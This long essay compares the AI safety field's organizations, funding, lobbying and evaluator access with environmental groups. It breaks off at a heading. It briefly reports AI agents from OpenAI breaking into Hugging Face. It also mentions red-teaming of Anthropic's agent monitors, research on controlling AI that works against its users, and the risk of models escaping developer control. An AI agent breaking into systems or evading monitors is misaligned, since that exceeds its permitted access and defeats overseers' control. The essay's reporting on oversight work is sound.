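The Sierra Club was sixty years old when it hired its first executive director. The oldest AI safety organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 with a founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a few private donors. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI first wanted to speed up the development of AI and turned to its dangers in 2005. Yudkowsky introduced MIRI's lead donor, the investor Peter Thiel, to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Some of the same people have funded both advanced AI development and work on its dangers ever since.

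Campos and Schiff call AI safety an elite-led project. They think it is more like the group of experts who worked on nuclear safety than like the climate movement. In November 2025, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise described a field whose people mostly worked behind the scenes in AI companies, governments and think tanks.

The AI safety field is still small. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time, including some inside AI companies, while the Sierra Club alone had about 800 staff in 2023. But AI safety pays better than conservation did. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, it can be a very well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London.

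Budgets are hard to compare. American charities can file their tax returns more than ten months after the year ends, so in late 2026 many public figures are still from 2024, before much of the recent growth.

### Institutes and evaluators

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security for policymakers, opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. That was about twenty times the Ford Foundation's first grant to NRDC, $410,000, which would have been worth about $2.7 million in 2019. An organization that can raise that much from one funder has little reason to recruit dues-paying members.

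The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was founded in 2022 and is based in San Francisco. Coefficient Giving has been one of its main funders. CAIS does its own research and supports other researchers. Its *Field Building Projects* lists workshops, competitions, fellowships and a computing cluster for them. CAIS also has a 501(c)(4) arm for lobbying, as EDF and NRDC do.

Evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. One evaluator, METR in Berkeley, California, started in 2022 as a project of another nonprofit and became independent the next year. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Its funding includes about $17 million arranged in 2024 by the Audacious Project, which raises money from wealthy people for selected charities. Redwood Research, founded in Berkeley in 2021, mostly studies how to keep control of an AI system that may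 be working against its users.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood, to investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

None of these organizations is known to give a vote to anyone outside its staff and board. This hardly matters for evaluators, because a large membership would not give them the technical skill they need or companies' permission to examine their systems. It matters more for groups that claim to speak for the public.

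### Washington groups and public campaigns

According to the policy writer Anton Leicht in *The Flood*, Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in July 2026, and most of them used the same narrow set of tactics. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a 501(c)(4), so it can lobby without limit. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, has run it since about 2023.

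Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which began in 2025. He helped build the conservative Tea Party movement and managed a Senate campaign. In Shapira's interview *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Steinhauser and his wife, Randan, described recruiting Republicans, parents and faith leaders. A group like this has few members, but its leader has organized people before, which matters if people learn to organize by doing it.

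Another Washington group, the Center for AI Policy, opened in 2023 to lobby Congress and ran out of money in 2025. It had no large dues-paying membership to support it after the large donors lost interest. Ten thousand members paying $50 a year each would have brought in $500,000 annually, enough to keep a few lobbyists at work.

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded in 2014, is probably the richest of the campaigning organizations. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million. The gift in effect became an endowment, though the institute could not have sold it all at that price. No environmental group had a comparable endowment in 1970. An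 organization with that much money doesn't have to please foundations or members, so its board decides whether to listen to anyone else.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has also moved into public campaigns. In October 2026 it announced that it was backing Team Human, a campaign by video creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, though that figure counts people more than once if they subscribe to several of the creators. The creators asked their audiences to sign a statement calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, and CAIS will deliver the signatures to legislators. The campaign could reach far more people than direct mail ever did, but signing takes even less effort than mailing a check, and signers are as unlikely to meet one another as direct-mail donors were.

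ControlAI, a British group, started as a think tank and then began writing to members of Parliament. *Overview AI Safety Outreach Grassroots Orgs*, a guide for would-be volunteers that seems to date from 2025, described ControlAI's plan as the most convincing of any listed group's but warned that ControlAI could not yet take in many volunteers. It described PauseAI as better prepared for them.

### What the grassroots groups report about themselves

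*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup from November 25, 2026, is the fullest list of volunteer and protest groups. Vael Gates compiled it with an anonymous coauthor. Most of the groups wrote their own entries, and nobody independently checked the claims, so the list is better evidence of which groups exist than of what they have achieved.

Gates argues that funders have given grassroots groups far too little compared with the rest of the field, in both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) money. Gates also thinks a group short of money starts to focus on survival and passes up chances to act. Michels expected similar caution from officials who depend on an organization for their living, but he was writing about large, established parties. If both are right, a group may become cautious either because its staff depend on it for their living or because it is short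 of money.

Gates has an interest in this question, having worked full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded the group Humans in Control. The roundup also describes many of its views as lightly held. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a comment on the 2025 guide, a PauseAI volunteer said that neither PauseAI nor its American counterpart had more than a few paid employees, which is very few for two of the best-known protest groups in a field of about 1,100 people.

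Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over as executive director that August. Humans in Control (2026) wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election, and eventually to win an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It asked readers of its announcement to volunteer, donate or introduce it to useful people. It set out to create a grassroots movement, but had a director before it had much of a following. It could still succeed, since the staff of small peace organizations launched mass campaigns three times in the last century, but it needs money to pay its director in the meantime.

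Two other groups show how varied this part of the field is. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was a high-school student. It has chapters of high-school and college students and cosponsored a California AI safety bill in 2024. Pull The Plug, a British group that interrupts industry events, launched in January 2026 and has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. Its organizers told a newspaper that their backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry, according to a report reposted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva.

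The secrecy is a problem even if the backer means well, as it was with the Sierra Club's money from the gas industry. Pull The Plug's supporters at least know which industry the group's money comes from, but unless the backer is named, they can't tell whether the backer's employer competes with the companies the group targets.

### PauseAI

PauseAI is the closest thing AI safety has to a membership federation. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023 to campaign for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. By October 2026 it was a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, is a former machine-learning engineer who, according to Longterm Wiki, joined in late 2023, when it relied on volunteers, and ran the French group before becoming chief executive.

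The national groups differ. Joseph Miller suspended his doctoral studies at Oxford to run the British one. Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* describes the French one as a volunteer association that also has an executive director.

PauseAI US is separate from the global PauseAI and has its own leaders. In making the case for building a movement, da Rui and Fournes noted that they were writing about PauseAI and not PauseAI US, which had a different team and approach. The volunteer who commented on the 2025 guide said the two organizations worked closely together. By September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* was reporting that they had "split acrimoniously". The blog took the global group's side, so its account of the Americans as "hostile and annoying" is one party's view. After the split, Americans who wanted to join had to choose between PauseAI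 US and the global group, which was only starting to expand into the United States.

PauseAI's volunteers seem to have had no vote on the split, unlike the Sierra Club's members, who voted on Hetch Hetchy. Meindertsma set PauseAI up as a Dutch *stichting*, a foundation that by law has no members. Volunteers may still have influence, since a group with few employees can't do much without them. French associations normally hold an annual assembly where members vote, so volunteers in France may have more formal say than those elsewhere.

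PauseAI grew quickly in the summer and autumn of 2026, by its own figures. Fournes said that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This surge may fade, as the direct-mail boom of the 1980s did. At 100 a week, PauseAI would gain about 5,200 sign-ups in a year, roughly a quarter of the Sierra Club's membership in 1959.

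People who sign up to help PauseAI pay no fees or dues and have no minimum hours. PauseAI also runs a server on the chat platform Discord, which Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes as public, so people can join the conversation without anyone at PauseAI knowing who they are. PauseAI's main requirement is that members not break the law. Volunteers who want to do more can join a local group, hand out leaflets, or write to a legislator.

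Some people do much more than sign a statement, and their work is much closer to what the old membership clubs did. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI conference, describes volunteers who learned to lobby, met their representatives and joined a protest. Local organizers had talked to people at festivals and kept following up with representatives who had not answered.

It would be useful to know how many of the 681 people who signed up with PauseAI in September were still active in November. If they were only as active as the members of a typical Sierra Club group in 2003, about 17 would be. The actual number should be higher, because PauseAI's recruits offered to volunteer, while most Sierra Club members had only sent money. But many of the recruits signed up during a frightening week and may not live near a local group, and the weekly totals don't measure how many ever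 came to a meeting.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest established funder, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which gifts and careers do the most good. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, with more for exceptional teams. The project funds technical research and the infrastructure around it, so someone who wants to open local chapters would need another funder.

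The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, supports a wider range of groups. Zvi (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had trouble finding worthy applicants when he first advised the fund in 2021. By 2025 there were plenty, and many were outgrowing what the fund could give them.

The newest source of funding is people who work or used to work at AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many of its early employees have promised part of their shares to charity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan points out that nobody outside Coefficient Giving has verified this projection. It also covers every cause, from hospitals to universities. If 1 percent went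 to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, eleven times the grant that supports Redwood.

Anthropic's listing has since gone ahead (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares, so much of this money may not arrive until 2027.

Chen also asks what would happen to safety funding if the AI companies lost most of their value. The companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, are heavily invested in AI, and he suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are too. Both put money into Anthropic in 2021. One commenter asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the chance of an 80 percent fall within two years. Claude gave 10 percent, and the commenter would have guessed higher. Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because it would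 probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly and the money was less needed.

That is some comfort to people who care about the cause, but an organization still has to pay salaries, and a company's shares can crash while its systems remain dangerous. The environmental law groups were safer in this respect. The Ford Foundation started with shares in Ford Motor Company but gradually sold them and had none left by 1974, so NRDC could sue over car exhaust without threatening its funder's endowment. Some donors who hold Anthropic shares evidently pay for campaigns to halt AI development even though they stand to lose a fortune if the campaigns succeed.

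Nobody seems to have published a total for how much of this money pays for organizing, but the few known figures suggest a small share. Redwood's grant alone would pay 120 organizers $100,000 a year each for three years, while the two PauseAI organizations had only a few employees each in 2025. Election spending is separate and much larger. Groups that want AI safeguards put $44.4 million into the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

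Small donors can fund some political work that large donors can't. Astral Codex Ten argues that wealthy donors have covered most of the obvious causes in AI safety, but that candidates and some partisan organizations can't accept certain kinds of institutional money. The field's best-known appeal for small gifts therefore presents them as a way around legal limits, whereas environmental groups needed them to cover basic expenses.

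Leicht expects newly rich employees either to give the few existing Washington groups more money than they can handle or to hold back from giving because they have so few groups to choose from. He wants donors to build a wider range of groups first.

### Staff first, members later

The older environmental groups had members before they had lobbyists. Most AI safety organizations instead started with specialists, as EDF and NRDC did, though the founders of PauseAI and Encode looked for volunteers from the beginning. EDF and NRDC had to recruit donors by mail, but a few large gifts have made that unnecessary for most AI safety organizations.

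Most AI safety organizations did not professionalize in the way the Sierra Club did, because they had no volunteer leaders to replace and no chapters to neglect. They also have no old membership to call on, whereas Audubon still had its chapters when its managers decided in the 1990s to go back to the field.

The environmental figures below come mainly from Kirkpatrick Sale's history and The Nation. Those in the 1990 column are from the nearest available year.

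| | Environmental groups, 1970 | Environmental groups, about 1990 | AI safety organizations, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Sierra Club 113,000; Audubon 81,500 | Sierra Club 650,000; Audubon 600,000 (both 1991) | Mostly none; Pull The Plug about 300; PauseAI counts volunteer sign-ups, at most 681 in a week |
| Chapters | Yes at the older clubs, though the Sierra Club had only 3 local groups below its chapters; none at EDF or NRDC | Sierra Club at least 174 local groups (about 1980); still none at EDF or NRDC | None at institutes or evaluators; PauseAI groups in 17 countries; Encode's student chapters |
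| Main funding | Dues and gifts; the Ford Foundation for the new law groups | Donors recruited by mail, foundations, wealthy individuals, some companies | A few very large donors and foundations, many of them invested in AI companies |
| Washington staff | Sierra Club 1 | Sierra Club 17 (1986); almost 90 lobbyists at the dozen or so main groups (mid-1980s) | A handful of advocacy groups, with no reliable count of staff |
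| Votes for members | Sierra Club members elected the board; EDF's board chose its own members | The same | None known at the staffed organizations; possibly in some national PauseAI groups |

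## What has access given AI safety organizations, and at what price?

An organization with no members to call on has to persuade a fairly small number of officials and executives. People in AI safety have been quite good at this. Transformer credits insiders with helping bring about the disclosure rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited staff from leading companies to evaluate their models. But Trump has since rescinded the executive order, and the EU has postponed parts of its law.

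### State laws

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was an early and ambitious attempt to regulate the most powerful models. Its sponsors included Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that the models didn't cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to disaster.

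In August 2024, legislators weakened California's SB 1047 by dropping a planned state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores got a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, through the legislature the same year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

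| Bill | What advocates sought | What companies accepted | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | A duty of care, a way to shut models down, yearly outside audits, lawsuits over catastrophes | Little, though Anthropic cautiously favored the amended bill | The new agency and most lawsuits before harm, then everything else with the veto |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside audits from 2030 | Anthropic endorsed the bill | The audits |
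| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025) | Safety plans, incident reports, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, fines of up to $30 million | Anthropic and OpenAI supported the version Hochul signed | The ban, and nine-tenths of the maximum fine |

Anthropic also backed Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a transparency bill.

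Companies accepted disclosure requirements much more readily than rules that could stop them from releasing a model. Disclosure is useful because the state can learn from incident reports that something has gone wrong. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the state keep a dangerous model off the market. The acid rain program required power plants to monitor their emissions and also capped those emissions, while AI safety advocates won only the equivalent of the monitoring.

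That retreat is documented, but it followed a veto and heavy lobbying against the bill, so it doesn't show that anyone softened their demands to stay friendly with a company. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, and his program again includes independently verified safety standards, with fines for violating them.

### Congress after the elections

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But they lack the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question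 combined AI with data centers, some of these voters may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of the leading bills, in July 2026. It would require developers of the largest models to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The main dispute is over whether it should preempt, or override, state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

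On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would also keep stricter state laws. Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said they were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

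Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company has shared with members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The three proposals differ most in who could halt a dangerous model and what would happen to state laws.

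| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocked in three areas as introduced, kept in Trahan's revision |
| SAFE AI Act (outline only) | The government, in a serious and immediate danger | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Some overridden |

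Congress has passed none of these, nor the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency is in place.

It's hard to say how much of this activity is due to AI safety organizations. Incidents at the companies and the voters' mood probably explain much of it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

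But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. Access is most useful in cases like this, because a specialist who sees a draft early can catch such a gap, whereas a thousand constituents calling to support the bill probably wouldn't.

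Access to a bill's sponsors helps much less when someone more powerful opposes the bill. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on safety plans and incident reports cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This fits Baumgartner and his colleagues' finding that the side with more high-level officials usually won lobbying fights in Washington.

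### Inside the companies

Evaluators need access more than anyone else in the field, because they can't test a model that a company keeps private. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities that a company's published safety plan would not have shown.

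On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to host outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a looser promise to work with external auditors or evaluators.

In October, Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind, with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

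The two companies had earlier sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

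METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of these terms. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could be useful to its rivals.

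METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust because, as with the waste figures from McDonald's and EDF, hardly anyone outside the partnership can check the evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hoped the program would be a first step toward keeping it.

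Evaluators' funding also varies. METR refuses payment from AI companies, as EDF refused it from McDonald's. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

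No law requires companies to give evaluators this access, so Anthropic or OpenAI could presumably end it or let an agreement lapse. METR would then keep its money and staff but lose access to much of what it wants to examine. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can therefore still have a reason not to offend it. A public promise like Amodei's reduces that danger somewhat, since breaking it would embarrass him.

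METR has criticized AI companies publicly despite the risk of losing its access to them. In September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate about OpenAI's agents and similar risks across the industry, and in November METR reported how much Anthropic had redacted. These examples show that an organization can have close access and still criticize companies in public, but two examples can't rule out quieter restraint, such as leaving a question unasked.

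### A pledge Anthropic took back

Companies can also withdraw promises that safety organizations worked to get. In September 2023 METR published a case for "responsible scaling policies", in which a company says what safeguards it will need before it builds more dangerous models. Anthropic had just adopted one that committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Defenders replied that Anthropic would now publish more about its risks and use outside reviewers, and that the policy described what the whole industry would have to do. They said all of this could help bring about legislation.

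Anthropic's loosening of its own rules is the clearest documented change of position in the field's dealings with the companies. METR went on reviewing Anthropic's risk reports that spring. If it had left in protest, outsiders would have known less about the company, though one could call its decision to stay dependence. The episode is better evidence of the limits of voluntary promises. SB 53 at least requires a large developer to publish a safety plan, and the company can't repeal that requirement by itself.

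Anthropic, by contrast, moved toward supporting stricter regulation. It had mostly supported transparency laws, but in June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder, he now wanted mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. This was much closer to what advocates had sought in 2024. He cited the abilities of a recent Anthropic model as evidence, so it is hard to credit the change to lobbying by safety groups.

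### Anthropic's money and the Bores race

Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation founded the group.

Public First Action is meant to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By September 2026 its Democratic arm had intervened in 15 primaries.

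One of these was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was running. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent millions against him, an affiliate of Public First Action spent to support him, and he lost. Politicians may well conclude that writing an AI safety law is politically dangerous, which is presumably what Leading the Future wanted. But Bores had several well-known opponents, so the result doesn't show how many votes the money changed. Public First Action also backed Wiener, who had written two such bills, and he won. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which wants less money in politics, thought that by September Leading the Future was "on the back foot" because voters had become so worried about AI.

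Preemption is the best issue for judging whether Anthropic's money has changed what Public First Action wants. The group supports state AI laws and opposes federal attempts to freeze them "without adequate federal safeguards", while Anthropic's draft bill would override some of them. If Public First Action accepted that part of the draft, critics would suspect that its donor had influenced the decision. But the group could argue that the draft's safeguards were adequate, which would be consistent with its stated position.

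So far the donation is evidence only that Anthropic and the group it funded are close. Anthropic may have picked the group because it already agreed with the company, as the gas executive Aubrey McClendon may have done with the Sierra Club. Here the donation is at least public, so voters and other safety groups know what to watch for.

### Safetywashing and regulatory capture

Some activists think the whole relationship with the companies is a mistake. They worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses the work of safety researchers to look responsible while continuing to build more dangerous systems. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry or let it "set the narrative". He complained that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys, although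 all are in the same race.

METR has tried to guard against this by publishing a clarification of its role, because people had come to believe that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm about anything serious. The reviewers' findings also count against the charge, since a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to invite outsiders to find holes in its monitoring. But even if the company is sincere and the evaluators do honest work, the main effect may be to reassure people if the company still builds the next model on the same schedule.

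It would help to know how often an outside finding has delayed or stopped a release. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He didn't credit outside evaluators with the delay. The charge of safetywashing looks strongest where a company also decides what an evaluator may publish, as Anthropic does with SecureBio, and weaker for METR.

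Opponents of regulation instead allege regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, compared calls for AI rules to AT&T's request for regulation in 1913. The company got a monopoly that lasted 70 years, he wrote. If he is right, AI safety groups are helping the largest developers shut out their competitors.

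Mark MacCarthy, who studies antitrust policy at Georgetown University, told The National that the comparison with AT&T was not quite accurate. He wants the government to require safety testing, and companies to be liable for the harm their models do. But he warned against vague agreements to slow down, because he blames the recent incidents on careless testing and design, not on better models.

The proposal's terms also count against Chilson's version of the charge. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so a small competitor would have no new duties.

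The capture charge is more persuasive when it focuses on what large companies would avoid. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only after convincing a judge that it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act without going to court first.

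Amodei's proposals of November 30 were stricter than the draft in some ways. They included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. But he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Casar, who wants a ban, replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. An organization that depended on Anthropic would probably show it by dropping an earlier demand for a pause. One that never wanted a pause may work with Amodei because it agrees with him.

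### Who could become a licensed evaluator

Some lawmakers want the federal government to license outside evaluators, which could make close ties to AI companies a legal problem. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) reports hearing from people involved in writing a bill that licensed evaluators might have to be for-profit businesses. They might also have to wait before hiring anyone who had left a leading AI company, and might be barred from taking money from funders with ties to such a company.

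The last condition could exclude any organization funded by Coefficient Giving, because that funder's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR and Apollo could fail one or more of the conditions. This account is secondhand, from private conversations whose rules kept the writer from naming anyone, and the final bill may contain none of these conditions.

The conditions also conflict. A ban on money from company-linked funders would be stricter than the independence evaluators themselves ask for, but a for-profit evaluator's most likely customers are the companies it would judge. ethanelasky fears that a company could then choose a weaker evaluator and use its license as a defense if something went wrong. The writer also found that congressional staff wanted to hear from AI safety researchers and that too few of these conversations were happening. The writer estimates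 that explaining the problem to the staff of one's own representative takes several hours, and METR's supporters could do that before the text is final.

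## Should AI safety build a mass movement?

People in AI safety disagree about whether to build the membership that most of their organizations lack. The evidence so far covers only about two years, and it supports alliances with people already organized for their own reasons more than it supports a single large movement against catastrophic risk.

### The case against

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thinks people join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and judge it by whether it wins those demands. Its leaders can't easily change these demands, because supporters see a new one as a betrayal and start to quarrel. But good AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement that had demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would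 by now be campaigning for something unworkable. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union could unite people with very different grievances because it had one large demand that stayed the same. AI safety advocates have mostly asked for things like transparency and whistleblower protection, which don't draw crowds.

This makes it hard to rally a crowd behind a technical threshold, but movements seldom need to. The people who turned out for the first Earth Day left the limit for sulfur dioxide to the EPA. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on how much computation goes into training a model, but lets the European Commission change it. An AI safety movement could similarly demand an agency with the power to stop dangerous models, and leave the tests to specialists.

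Leicht also points out that nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could measure their progress by the number of deaths. AI safety has no such measure, and campaigners may celebrate an apparent win while the danger grows, for example if a company keeps a powerful model off the market but goes on using it internally. Incident reports could eventually help. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says her revised FRONTIER Act would make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. But the number of reports can also rise because companies have started to look harder.

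Most people who want AI regulated worry about jobs, children, the environment or the power of big companies rather than extinction. A large movement would have to recruit them, and Leicht expects their issues to come to dominate it, especially as populist candidates prepare for 2028. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm such an alliance. One of his examples was the argument over how much water data centers use.

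Leicht's last concern is credibility. Officials already trust some AI safety experts, and the public already leans toward regulation. He thinks a movement would put both advantages at risk. Officials take a wave of angry calls seriously because they assume each caller speaks for many people who didn't call. If they learn that a few wealthy donors paid to organize the callers, they will discount those calls, and perhaps spontaneous ones too. Radical groups can sometimes help moderate ones, but Leicht thinks this requires the public to see the two as separate, which is difficult when the same few donors fund much of the field.

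He would rather have many small organizations, each speaking for one group of people on one subject. His model is Encode, which combined its youth membership with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Other organizations could speak for workers, or for artists worried about copyright.

### The case for

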